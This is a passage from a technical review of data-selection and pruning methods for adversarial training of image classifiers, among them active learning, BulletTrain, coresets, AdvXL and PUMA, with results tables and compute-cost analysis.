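For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). Then f(x) = 20 and ‖w‖² = 25, so η = (−2.4, −3.2). Its length is 4, the distance from x to the boundary. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, takes the step that the formula gives, and repeats this from the new point until the answer changes. With more than two classes, it moves towards the nearest of the approximate boundaries. (Other researchers have used DeepFool margins to prune labelled data.)

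Ducoffe and Precioso label the images with the shortest adversarial perturbations. They add each image and its attacked copy to the training set with the same label, so each label provides two training examples. On MNIST, drawings from Quick-Draw, and photographs of shoes and handbags, 1,000 labels chosen this way gave clean accuracy 1.0 to 4.1 points higher than random selection. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, 1,210 labels were enough to match the clean accuracy of training on all 60,000. Some of the gain may come from the attacked copies, which the random baseline didn't have.

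They also claim that the method makes networks more robust, but they never tested their networks under attack. They measured only clean accuracy, the number of labels, running time, and whether images chosen for one network are useful to another.

Guo and colleagues tested the DeepFool selection rule without the attacked copies. With ordinary training, it gave no useful robustness. With adversarial training, it gave lower robust accuracy than random selection in every setting after the last round, though sometimes only slightly. On VGG16 it reached 35.5% robust accuracy and 78.1% clean accuracy, compared with 35.7% and 70.0% for random selection. Someone who cared about both would prefer the DeepFool rule on VGG16, but it had no such advantage on PreActResNet-18.

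In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) generate the additional adversarial examples with formal verification, which searches for violations of a robustness requirement by mathematical proof instead of by following gradients. They found these examples much more useful than those from gradient-based attacks, but they report better generalisation, not better robustness. *SAGE* (2025) does address robustness, but for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, and it uses active learning to train a component that selects a defence, not to train one robust image classifier. Labelling 1% of the attack data could match or exceed the results of full labelling.

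### Are labels the bottleneck?

An active learner has a pool of unlabelled images by definition, but the networks that Guo and colleagues trained never learn from the images left in it. Two papers from 2019 put such images to use. The penalty in TRADES requires no labels. A trainer can therefore learn from unlabelled images in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones.
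3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, combined predicted labels with a TRADES-like penalty. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images alone, the strongest supervised method reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and using their true labels raised it only to 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the three figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. They claim in the abstract that their method captures over 95% of the improvement from labelled data, but these figures give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN.

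Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from the web. Robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the additional images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, 531,000 additional images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. When they kept only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels, they matched the robustness of TRADES with all 50,000. This result overstates the saving in labels, because they had chosen the web images with a classifier trained on every CIFAR-10 label.

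Both papers explain the effect with a simple model. Each example is x = yμ + noise, where y is +1 or −1, and the classifier estimates μ by averaging y·x over the examples. If a third of the predicted labels are wrong, the average keeps only a third of the signal (2/3 − 1/3), but averaging over more examples still reduces the noise, and roughly nine times as many would make up for the errors. In this model, robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, but the extra ones don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion.

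Experiments with wrong labels support this. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong predicted labels rose from 7% to 23%. Using active learning to improve the first classifier by a few points would therefore add little robustness. Active learning could still help where that classifier is poor. Its usual selection rules would also suit the first classifier better than the robust model, because the first classifier trains on clean images. Neither paper tested active learning with predicted labels.

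The unlabelled images have to be relevant. With 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues reached 48.6% robust accuracy using 32,000 web images and 54.1% using unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 training set helped, but adding 500,000 with looser filtering made the network less robust than TRADES under their strongest attack. That attack also reduced the benefit of the 200,000 images from 5.1 points to 0.8 for the same network, although larger networks gained more. They ran their experiments with few labels only against the weaker attack, so the small gap between using predicted and true labels in those experiments is less certain than it looks.

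### Fewer labels, more computation

Using unlabelled images saves labelling but not computation, because adversarial training has to generate attacks on them too. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, each epoch processes nine times as many images as it would with the labelled ones alone.

The active learning loop can take even more computation, since it trains the model again after every batch of labels. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues went from 1,000 to 25,000 labels in 48 rounds of 500, and the training sets in those rounds add up to 636,000 images. If every round ran for as many epochs as one run on the full dataset, the loop would take almost 13 times as much computation as that run, even though it left half of the images unlabelled. Scoring the unlabelled images would add to that computation.

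Labeling more images per round reduces the computation. With four rounds of 6,000 labels, training would process 64,000 images per epoch in total, only 28% more than one full-data run. Random selection doesn't need the loop, so a trainer can label 25,000 random images at once and train on them once, with half the computation of a full run. DRE's gain of about a point on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks would have to justify the extra computation.

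## Is it better to keep the data and attack fewer examples?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack, so keeping every image but attacking only those where an attack is likely to help can also save computation. When Li and colleagues compared this approach with coresets, attacking fewer images preserved much more robustness, although it saved less time per epoch on CIFAR-10. The saving is limited because the network still has to process every image.

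### How BulletTrain decides what to attack

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, sort the training images into three groups by how the current network handles them:

- **Outliers:** the network misclassifies the clean image.
- **Boundary examples:** the network classifies the clean image correctly but gets the attacked copy wrong.
- **Robust examples:** the network classifies both correctly.

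Hua and colleagues expected attacks to help most on boundary examples, since the network already withstands attacks on robust examples and gets outliers wrong without any attack. An image can move between these three groups as the network learns.

They checked this on MNIST, where a network trained with seven attack steps on every image reached 90.6% robust accuracy. They then left one group at a time unattacked. Robust accuracy never reached 40% without attacks on boundary examples, but it reached 89.2% without attacks on robust examples. Skipping attacks on outliers raised it by about a percentage point, which fits the evidence that hard examples can damage robust training. The experiment saved no computation, because they had to attack every image to find its group.

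To save computation, BulletTrain has to predict the groups from clean images alone. It scores each image by the variance of the network's class probabilities, and adds a minus sign if the network's answer is wrong. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.161, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have a variance of 0.002. A high variance means the network is confident, which usually means the image is far from the decision boundary.

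For each batch, the method then works as follows:

1. Treat every image with a negative score as an outlier.
2. Take the network's average accuracy on attacked images in recent batches, and multiply it by 0.8 to be cautious. The result is the estimated share of robust examples.
3. Treat that share of the batch, starting with the highest scores, as robust, and the remaining images as boundary examples.
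4. Use ten PGD steps on boundary examples, up to two larger steps on robust examples, and none on outliers.
5. Update the weights using the whole batch.

Suppose the network misclassifies 18 of 100 images and its recent accuracy under attack is 67.5%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 54 robust examples, which leaves 28 boundary examples. These are the average shares in one of the CIFAR-10 runs. The attack takes 28 × 10 + 54 × 2 = 388 steps instead of 1,000. Adding one pass per image to update the weights brings the total to 488 passes instead of 1,100, or 2.3 times fewer. The measured speed-up was 2.2×.

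The scores take almost no extra computation in TRADES, which already computes predictions on clean images. PGD training uses only attacked images, so it would need an extra forward pass for each clean image.

### BulletTrain's own results

Hua and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at a limit of about 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured speed-up |
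|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps on every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1× |
| BulletTrain, 10 steps on boundary and 2 on robust examples | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.2× |
| BulletTrain, 10 steps on boundary and 0 on robust examples | 87.50% | 52.10% | 2.7× |
| BulletTrain, 3 steps on boundary and 2 on robust examples | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0× |
| Fast training, two steps on every image | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0× |

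The last two rows are the most informative because both runs average about two steps per image, yet BulletTrain is 5.4 points more robust. It treats boundary and robust examples almost alike here, so most of the advantage probably comes from not attacking outliers, or from differences in step size between the two methods. The part of the scheme that takes the most computation, ten steps on boundary examples, added only 0.4 points. Hua and colleagues don't compare BulletTrain with attacking randomly chosen images, a comparison that would show how much the sorting contributes.

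With MART, taking two attack steps on robust examples raised robust accuracy from 57.4% to 58.7% at 1.9× the speed. For TRADES, the BulletTrain paper also tested networks against stronger versions of PGD, with 100 and 1,000 steps, and found almost no difference between those trained with and without BulletTrain. It didn't use AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues tested BulletTrain on a ResNet-18, and the results were less favourable. On CIFAR-10, BulletTrain lowered robust accuracy by 1.1 points with TRADES and 3.2 with MART. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points with TRADES and lowered it by 1.1 with MART. The losses were larger under bigger perturbations. Under PGD at 16/255, BulletTrain lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with MART from 19.5% to 13.3%. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.3 points in all four settings. BulletTrain therefore seems to save time and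 improve clean accuracy but lose some robustness.

### BulletTrain compared with coresets

In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, every network trained for 100 epochs. Adv-GLISTER, which picks images that should most reduce the loss on attacked validation images, and Adv-GRAD-MATCH each used 30% of CIFAR-10 at a time. These are the results with TRADES:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | Speed-up |
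|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, all attacked | 82.73% | 49.06% | 416 | 1× |
| BulletTrain | 84.60% | 47.93% | 193 | 2.16× |
| Adv-GLISTER | 77.62% | 41.61% | 121 | 3.45× |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 75.67% | 42.19% | 138 | 3.01× |
| Adv-GLISTER and BulletTrain | 79.21% | 40.77% | 73 | 5.66× |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH and BulletTrain | 77.57% | 41.94% | 87 | 4.76× |

BulletTrain saves 223 seconds per epoch but loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy. Adv-GLISTER saves another 72 seconds but loses another 6.3 points. The table alone can't show which method is better for a given amount of compute, because the speeds differ and the networks trained on coresets get fewer than a third as many weight updates.

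Two coreset runs of 200 epochs each took more total time than 100 epochs of BulletTrain, and their robust accuracy was still more than 4 points lower. On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, BulletTrain was both more robust and faster after the same number of epochs, with 23.9% robust accuracy at a 2.23× speedup, compared with 20.6% at 1.91× for Adv-GLISTER. With MART on CIFAR-100, the choice is less clear because Adv-GRAD-MATCH was faster than BulletTrain and its robust accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

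Adding BulletTrain to coreset training speeds it up further with little loss of robustness. With Adv-GLISTER, it shortened each epoch by 40% and lowered robustness by 0.8 points. But the combined speed-up was 5.66×, less than the 7.5× expected from multiplying the separate speed-ups of 3.45× and 2.16×. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues found more boundary examples when they trained on coresets, and BulletTrain uses the most steps on those images. Another is that BulletTrain doesn't reduce the time spent selecting the coreset.

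These results don't settle whether attacking fewer images is generally better than removing data. Both coreset methods change their subset every 20 epochs, so neither removes images permanently. Other rules for removing images have also done better. Dong and colleagues lost less than a point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack after permanently removing the hardest 40% of CIFAR-10. That would make each later run about 1.7 times faster, although ranking the images by difficulty took ten full runs.

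The comparison also does not include a random coreset or a shorter run on the full data, such as 46 epochs of ordinary TRADES, which would take as long as 100 epochs of BulletTrain.

### Other ways to choose which images to attack

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, look for vulnerable images without using gradients. Every four epochs, they add random noise of up to 60 brightness steps to each pixel, and separately draw up to five grid lines in each direction. They do this three times and select the images for which the network's prediction changes, about 30–40% of the training set. Every third weight update then uses attacked copies of these images, and the other updates use all the images without attacks.

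Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because most of its changes to the output cancel out. In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, noise of up to 60 steps typically shifts the output about a sixth as far as an attack of 4 steps. The filter may therefore select images sensitive to visible noise instead of those most vulnerable to small attacks.

| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy, before → after | Training time, before → after |
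|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.71% → 98.71% | 37.9 → 10.8 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.10% → 85.46% | 49.7 → 25.1 hours |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 83.52% → 81.84% | 64.1 → 53.5 hours |

Gupta and Narayan give the perturbation limit for each test but don't name the attack, so the robust accuracies are hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 figures look too high for a strong attack. Li and colleagues' TRADES network reached only 69.2% against PGD at the same limit of 4/255, though it was smaller. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five most likely, which is an easier test than usual.

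It is also unclear which training attack they used on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call it FGSM but say that training with it takes 8–9 times as long as ordinary training, which fits seven-step PGD much better than a one-step attack. Since they attack images in only a third of the updates, they would save time whichever images they chose. They don't compare the filter with choosing images at random, so there is no evidence that the filter itself helps.

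*Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, EUSIPCO 2022) selects images after the attack instead of before it. The method attacks every image in a batch with 20-step PGD, passes the clean and attacked copies through the network, and updates the weights using only the half with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this reduced training time by 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771. The saving is small because the attack accounts for most of the computation, and every image is still attacked.

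They report better clean accuracy and about the same robust accuracy, but tested only with PGD. After a few epochs, the selection shifted from mostly attacked copies towards clean images, which needs explaining. An attacked copy should have a higher loss than its original, so attacked copies should always make up at least half of the selection. If they made up less than half, the attack may not have been raising the loss as intended.

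Chen and Lee's data filtering method (2024) is based on the claim that some examples are "inefficient" for adversarial training. Chen's doctoral thesis, *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (2025), derives an upper bound on the error under attack and uses a heuristic to decide how to treat such examples. According to the thesis abstract, this makes training more efficient without any loss of robustness. But the abstract gives no speed-up for the method and doesn't name the attack used to measure robustness, so there is too little information to rank the method against BulletTrain.

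Researchers have also tried attacking fewer examples in text classification, where attacks are especially slow because they usually have to run other neural networks. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) proposes generating adversarial versions of only 20% of the training set in each epoch, and reports that using fewer adversarial examples often gave better results.

### Methods from 2025

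Ye and colleagues attack 25% of each batch and train on the clean versions of all the images. They measure an image's margin as the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The chance of attacking an image is inversely proportional to the size of its margin, so an image with a margin of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 5. They also tried choosing images whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the batch. These are their CIFAR-10 results under 40-step PGD:

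| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| 25%, random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| 25%, by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| 25%, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Unlike the tests of BulletTrain and of Gupta and Narayan's filter, this experiment includes a random baseline, and choosing images by margin beat it by 10 points. But there are reasons to doubt the size of that gap. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, yet the random baseline was 7 points worse on clean images than full PGD training. The network trained without attacks also kept 11.6% robust accuracy, whereas such networks usually fall to almost zero, which suggests the test was weak. Ye and colleagues say they evaluated their networks with AutoAttack, but they report only PGD results.

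The speed-up was also smaller than the nearly 2× reported. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a speed-up of 1.3×. Based on the number of passes, we would expect almost 3×.

Feng, Fan and Sun (2025), in *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, also use each image's margin to estimate how vulnerable it is, and filter the data for fast adversarial training using that estimate. Their experiments include ImageNet-1K as well as the two CIFAR datasets. They claim that their method achieves better clean and robust accuracy than existing fast methods and is "up to 76% more efficient". That could mean a speed-up of 4.2×, if training takes 76% less time, or 1.76×, if it is 76% faster.

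### Why the cost still grows with the dataset

If a trainer keeps every image, each epoch includes at least one pass per image to update the weights. The total is

passes per epoch = number of images × (1 + average attack steps per image)

Methods such as BulletTrain reduce only the second term in the brackets. In the example above, the average number of attack steps per image falls from 10 to 3.88, so each image takes 4.88 passes instead of 11. That gives 244,000 passes per epoch on CIFAR-10 and about 6.2 million on ImageNet-1K. If the share of boundary examples stays the same, doubling the dataset doubles the number of passes. A larger dataset might contain a smaller share of boundary examples, but each added image would need at least one pass even if it were never attacked.

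Attacking fewer images saves a smaller share of training time when each attack takes less computation, whereas the share saved by removing images stays the same. Skipping every attack would make training 11 times faster with ten-step PGD, but only twice as fast with one-step FGSM. With FGSM, attacking just the 28% of images near the boundary would give a speed-up of about 1.6×. This may be why Gupta and Narayan saved so little time on ImageNet, where they started from the method of Shafahi and colleagues, which already generates attacks with almost no extra computation.

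## Why do most selection methods not scale to large datasets?

Few researchers have tried removing data from adversarial training on datasets much larger than CIFAR-10, so there is little direct evidence that selection methods fail there. But the way the methods work creates four obstacles:

- Scores based on training history require a full training run before the trainer can remove anything.
- Coreset methods attack the whole dataset every time they choose a new subset.
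- Tables of gradients or similarities grow much faster than the dataset.
- Training on a very large dataset shows each image only a few times, or once, which leaves little history to score and little time to recover the cost of selection.

The largest adversarial training runs, on more than a billion images, cut their cost by using smaller images and weaker attacks.

### Scores that need a full run first

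Nieth and colleagues score each image by how much the network's confidence fluctuates within ten-epoch windows, averaged over the whole of training. Removing 25% of the images therefore requires first training on all of them. Nieth and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the score unsuitable for pruning a large dataset directly.

Such a score can still save compute if the trainer reuses it. Suppose that scoring takes F full runs and each later run leaves out a share p of the images. Then R later runs cost F + R(1 − p) full runs instead of R, so the score pays for itself when

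R > F / p

With one scoring run and 25% of the data removed, the savings from four later runs offset the scoring run, whereas the ranking by Dong and colleagues needs 25. Four later runs are realistic because tuning a network often means training it many times with different settings. One of those runs may have to use the full dataset anyway, in which case computing the scores during that run adds almost no computation.

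The speed-ups that Nieth and colleagues report don't include the scoring run. They are also hard to interpret, because removing 25% of the images should make training 1.33 times faster, but the paper's table gives 1.55× for their score and 2.83× for random removal under the ℓ∞ limit. The researchers chose the best epoch using a validation set, so the figures may measure the time to reach that epoch.

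Computing the score during ordinary training takes less compute, about an eleventh as much as ten-step PGD training over the same number of epochs. F is then about 0.09, and removing 25% of the images saves compute in the first adversarial run. When Nieth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, removing 25% of the images gave a robust accuracy of 50.2%, about halfway between the results for random removal and for removal using scores from adversarial training. Removing 50% gave 39.5%, more than 5 points below random removal.

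Another way to reduce F is to score the images with a small network and train a larger one on the selected images, as some methods for ordinary training do. Dong and colleagues found that difficulty rankings are similar across network designs, which suggests that this could work for adversarial training too.

### Attacking the whole dataset at every selection

Coreset methods don't need a complete training history, but they need fresh attacks, because the gradients depend on the network's current weights. A simple model gives the cost of coreset training relative to training on all the images:

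relative cost ≈ k + s / T

Training on coresets takes k + s/T times the compute of a full run, where k is the share of images kept, s is the compute for one selection, measured in epochs of full training, and T is the number of epochs between selections. With ten-step PGD, selection takes ten forward-backward passes per image for the attack and one forward pass for the last-layer gradient. A training epoch takes eleven forward-backward passes per image, so s is just under 1. With a new coreset every 20 epochs, keeping 50% of the images takes about 0.5 + 1/20 = 0.55 of the compute of a full run, and keeping 30% takes about 0.35.

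The table compares these estimates with the speed-ups that Dolatabadi and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured:

| Share kept | Predicted speed-up | Dolatabadi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.7–2.1× | 1.9–2.0× |
| 30% | 2.9× | 3.0–3.1× | 3.0–3.5× |

The model is roughly right but usually underestimates the speedup slightly. A few runs were faster than the smaller dataset alone can explain, since keeping half of the images can give at most a 2× speedup and keeping 30% at most 3.3×. Adv-GLISTER probably exceeded this limit because it sets aside 10% of the data for validation, so 30% of the remainder is only 27% of the original dataset. The 2.1× speedup in a run on ImageNet-100 has no such explanation, so these timings are probably only accurate to within a few per cent.

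Changing the number of selections gives a more direct estimate of s. When Li and colleagues increased the number of selections over 200 epochs from four to nine, the speed-up fell from 2.83× to 2.75× for Adv-GRAD-MATCH and from 3.15× to 2.93× for Adv-GLISTER. These drops imply that s is about 0.4 epochs per selection for Adv-GRAD-MATCH and 0.95 for Adv-GLISTER.

A weaker attack makes selection much faster. Dolatabadi and colleagues used a one-step attack for selection and still trained 1.77 times faster when they chose a new coreset every epoch. If each selection had taken as long as a full epoch, that run would have taken 50% longer than training on all the images. Their timings imply that one selection took as long as 0.06 to 0.16 epochs, depending on the length of the warm start.

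A warm start on all the images adds to the cost. If it takes a share w of the schedule, the model becomes

relative cost ≈ w + (1 − w)(k + s / T)

A warm start lasting a tenth of the schedule limits the speed-up to 10×, however small the coreset is. Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid the extra computation by skipping epochs after the warm start, so that 30 full epochs replace 60 half-size ones. Their speed-ups are therefore close to 1/k despite the long warm start.

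Nothing in the model depends on the number of images. A larger dataset lengthens selection and training by the same factor. Attacking every image therefore doesn't make coresets save a smaller share of the time on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10, as long as both runs have the same number of epochs.

### Storing and comparing gradients

Memory use grows much faster than the dataset. The last-layer gradient for one image has (features × classes) entries. At four bytes per entry, the gradients for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take about 1 GB in a network with 512 features. For ImageNet-1K and a network with 2,048 features, each gradient has about 2 million entries, and the gradients for all 1.28 million images take about 10 TB. ImageNet-1K has 26 times as many images, and each gradient is 400 times as long.

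Several approximations reduce this:

| What the trainer stores | CIFAR-10, 512 features | ImageNet-1K, 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer gradient of every image | 1.0 GB | 10.5 TB |
| Average gradient of each batch of 20 | 51 MB | 524 GB |
| Average gradient of each batch of 512 | 2 MB | 20 GB |
| Prediction errors of every image | 2 MB | 5.1 GB |
| Prediction errors and features of every image | 104 MB | 15.6 GB |
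| Similarity between every pair of images | 10 GB | 6.6 TB |

The prediction errors are the network's class probabilities minus the correct answer. They are the gradient for the last layer's bias terms, so they are a natural short substitute for the full gradient. But they don't include the image's features. Suppose two images both have prediction errors (−0.4, 0.4), while their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A method that uses only the errors treats the images as duplicates. Their full last-layer gradients have an inner product of zero, so neither image can replace the other.

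Storing the features as well solves this without losing any precision. Each entry in the last-layer gradient is one prediction error multiplied by one feature, so the two short lists contain everything in the long one. The inner product of two gradients is also easy to calculate:

g₁ · g₂ = (r₁ · r₂)(h₁ · h₂)

where r is the list of prediction errors and h the list of features. The 10 TB is therefore the cost of a simple implementation, and a trainer could store the same information in about 16 GB.

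The search itself is harder to speed up. Each time GRAD-MATCH picks an image, it compares every remaining candidate with the unmatched part of the gradient, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Choosing half of the images takes about 0.9 billion comparisons on CIFAR-10 and 610 billion on ImageNet-1K. CRAIG has a similar problem because it needs the similarity between every pair of images. Comparing images only within their own class would reduce the table of similarities for ImageNet-1K from 6.6 TB to 6.6 GB, but CRAIG could no longer weigh images from different classes against each other.

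Selecting whole batches shortens both the table and the search. With batches of 512, ImageNet-1K has 2,500 candidates, and choosing half of them takes 2.3 million comparisons. The drawback is that batches of this size differ from each other only about 1/23 as much as single images do.

Dolatabadi and colleagues combine batches with last-layer gradients, and Xu and colleagues do the same with gradients from the last part of the network. Li and colleagues don't say which part of the gradient they use. Last-layer methods ignore how an image would change the earlier layers, where most of the weights are. None of these papers measures how much that matters under attack.

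### Too few repeats of each image

In CIFAR-10 experiments, the network typically sees each image 100 to 300 times. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used about 1.3 billion web images, and its main training phase processed 5.12 billion samples, or about four views of each image. A score based on a ten-epoch window can't be computed for such a run, and an image can have at most two forgetting events. A trainer can also generate new images for every step, and then no image has a history. Nieth and colleagues therefore estimate the scores of generated images from similar images that they have already scored.

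Coresets also save less compute in short runs. If a single selection takes as much compute as one epoch, it adds 25% of the compute of a full four-epoch run. Selecting half of the images and training on them would then take 75% of the full run's compute, so the speed-up would be 1.3× instead of 1.8×. In a one-epoch run, it would take 150%, which is more than training on all the images. This seems to me the most serious of the four obstacles, because better storage or a faster search wouldn't remove it. A trainer would need a score that takes much less compute than an attack.

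Very large runs usually have a fixed number of samples to process rather than a fixed number of epochs. If the trainer removes half of the images but keeps that number the same, the network trains on each remaining image twice as often and training takes just as long. Removing data would then help only if it improved the network.

Wang and colleagues tested adding data instead of removing it. They trained a network on ImageNet-1K for 256 million samples, about 200 epochs, and then trained the same design for as many samples after adding ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images. With no additional compute, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%, and clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%. Training on more distinct images therefore worked better than repeating the same ones more often. A good selection rule could still work, but it would have to make up for the loss of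 variety.

### What failed and what nobody tried

Nieth and colleagues' claim that earlier selection methods don't scale doesn't rest on experiments of their own. The published experiments give a more mixed picture:

| Method | Largest dataset in adversarial training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the third epoch (Kaufmann and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Cheap to compute, but no better than random removal |
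| Learning stability (Dong and colleagues) | Tiny-ImageNet | Worked, but the ranking took ten full runs |
| Adv-GLISTER and Adv-GRAD-MATCH (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | Saved time, but lost robustness |
| CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | Saved about as much time as on CIFAR-10 |
| Robustness-aware coresets (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet-1K | Saved time after a change to fit the gradients in memory |

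The only clear failure to scale is the memory problem that Xu and colleagues had to work around on ImageNet-1K. The other methods either already had problems on small datasets or were never tested on a large one.

Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell on CIFAR-100 because their methods struggle with more complex data. Their results don't really support this, because robust accuracy fell by fewer points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although they also kept more of the CIFAR-100 data. They leave large datasets for future work.

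### How the largest runs reduce their cost

Wang and colleagues call their training method AdvXL. It has a long first phase with small images and weak attacks, followed by a short phase with full-size images and stronger attacks. They tested the parts on ImageNet-1K with a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. These are the results after both phases, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at 4/255:

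| Images in the first phase | Compute for the first phase | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 pixels | 1× | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 112 × 112 pixels | 0.25× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 224 × 224, with 75% of patches hidden at random | 0.25× | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking every image cut compute by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first phase halved the compute again without reducing robustness. Without the short second phase, the network trained on small images reached only 39.3%.

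They then trained a network with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Many web images have no class label, so the network learned to match each attacked image with its caption. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, and training it took about 12 times as much compute. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times as much compute as this run.

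A 2025 successor uses the same approach. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, from scratch on DataComp-1B. They call the result ΔCLIP. Training had three phases:

| Image size | Attack steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 2 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | 512 million |
| 336 × 336 | 4 | 128 million |

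If compute is proportional to the number of pixels and passes, this schedule takes about a ninth of the compute of training with the largest images and four attack steps throughout. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

ΔCLIP reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 4/255, without training on that dataset's labels. The best earlier model in the comparison, a CLIP network adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, reached 42.5%. ΔCLIP is a larger network and uses larger images, so its training data may not explain the whole difference.

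Other researchers have also recently tried to make adversarial training practical at this scale. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how more generated images and larger networks affect adversarial training on ImageNet. They found that the loss could start to oscillate, which led to overfitting. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes AdvXL networks among the robust image encoders it compares.

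Fine-tuning an existing network needs far less data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on web images and their captions, and one preliminary experiment used only 100,000 pairs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 33.6% over 14 datasets, but the perturbation limit was 1/255, a quarter of the main limit used for AdvXL. The choice of data mattered in these experiments, since fine-tuning on ImageNet with a similar loss did not improve robustness.

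Neither AdvXL nor ΔCLIP has a selection step, but both started from data that others had already filtered. DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion image–text pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion, so about 90% of the pool had been removed before adversarial training began. The filter was chosen because it worked well for ordinary training, but a filter that suits ordinary training can be the wrong one for robustness. Neither paper compares the filtered set with a random sample of the original pool, so we can't tell from their results whether the filter helped or harmed robustness.

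## What works when the training set holds millions of generated images?

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks train on millions of images made by diffusion models. With that much data, which images are removed matters less than it does with the original 50,000. In one experiment with a million generated images, removing 22% of the training set at random lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. Two selection methods, PUMA and one other, did slightly better. Most of PUMA's improvement comes from weaker attacks on hard images. The other method beat random removal under the ℓ∞ limit only when it kept the classes balanced.

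### What there is to save

Both methods use a training recipe from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The recipe fixes the number of images per epoch, so pruning doesn't shorten training. With a million generated images, each epoch uses 15,000 images from the original CIFAR-10 and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, training uses each generated image about 14 times, or about 18 times if 22% of the generated images are pruned.

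Pruning doesn't reduce the work of generating images either, because the trainer has to generate each image before scoring it. Neither paper reports training times for its experiments with a million generated images.

The recipe also includes a filter. Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class. They did not filter sets of more than a million images. A set of "one million generated images" may therefore already lack the images that are hardest for a classifier to recognise.

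### A model in which the true boundary is known

Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, found that which images are best to remove depends on the size of the dataset. To explain why, they used a simple model with two linear classifiers, a teacher and a student. Each example is a list of 200 random numbers. The teacher labels it by the sign of the first number, x₁, so the example's margin is the absolute value of x₁. The student must learn this rule from labelled examples.

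Sorscher and colleagues had used the same model for ordinary training in 2022. If the student trains on every example, its error falls inversely with the number of examples, so ten times as many examples reduce it to a tenth. If the trainer removes the examples with the largest margins, which are the easiest ones, the error can fall exponentially, with each fixed addition of data reducing it by the same factor. But this works only with more than about two examples for each number in the input, or 400 examples in this model. With fewer, the student overfits to the hard examples, so the trainer should remove those instead.

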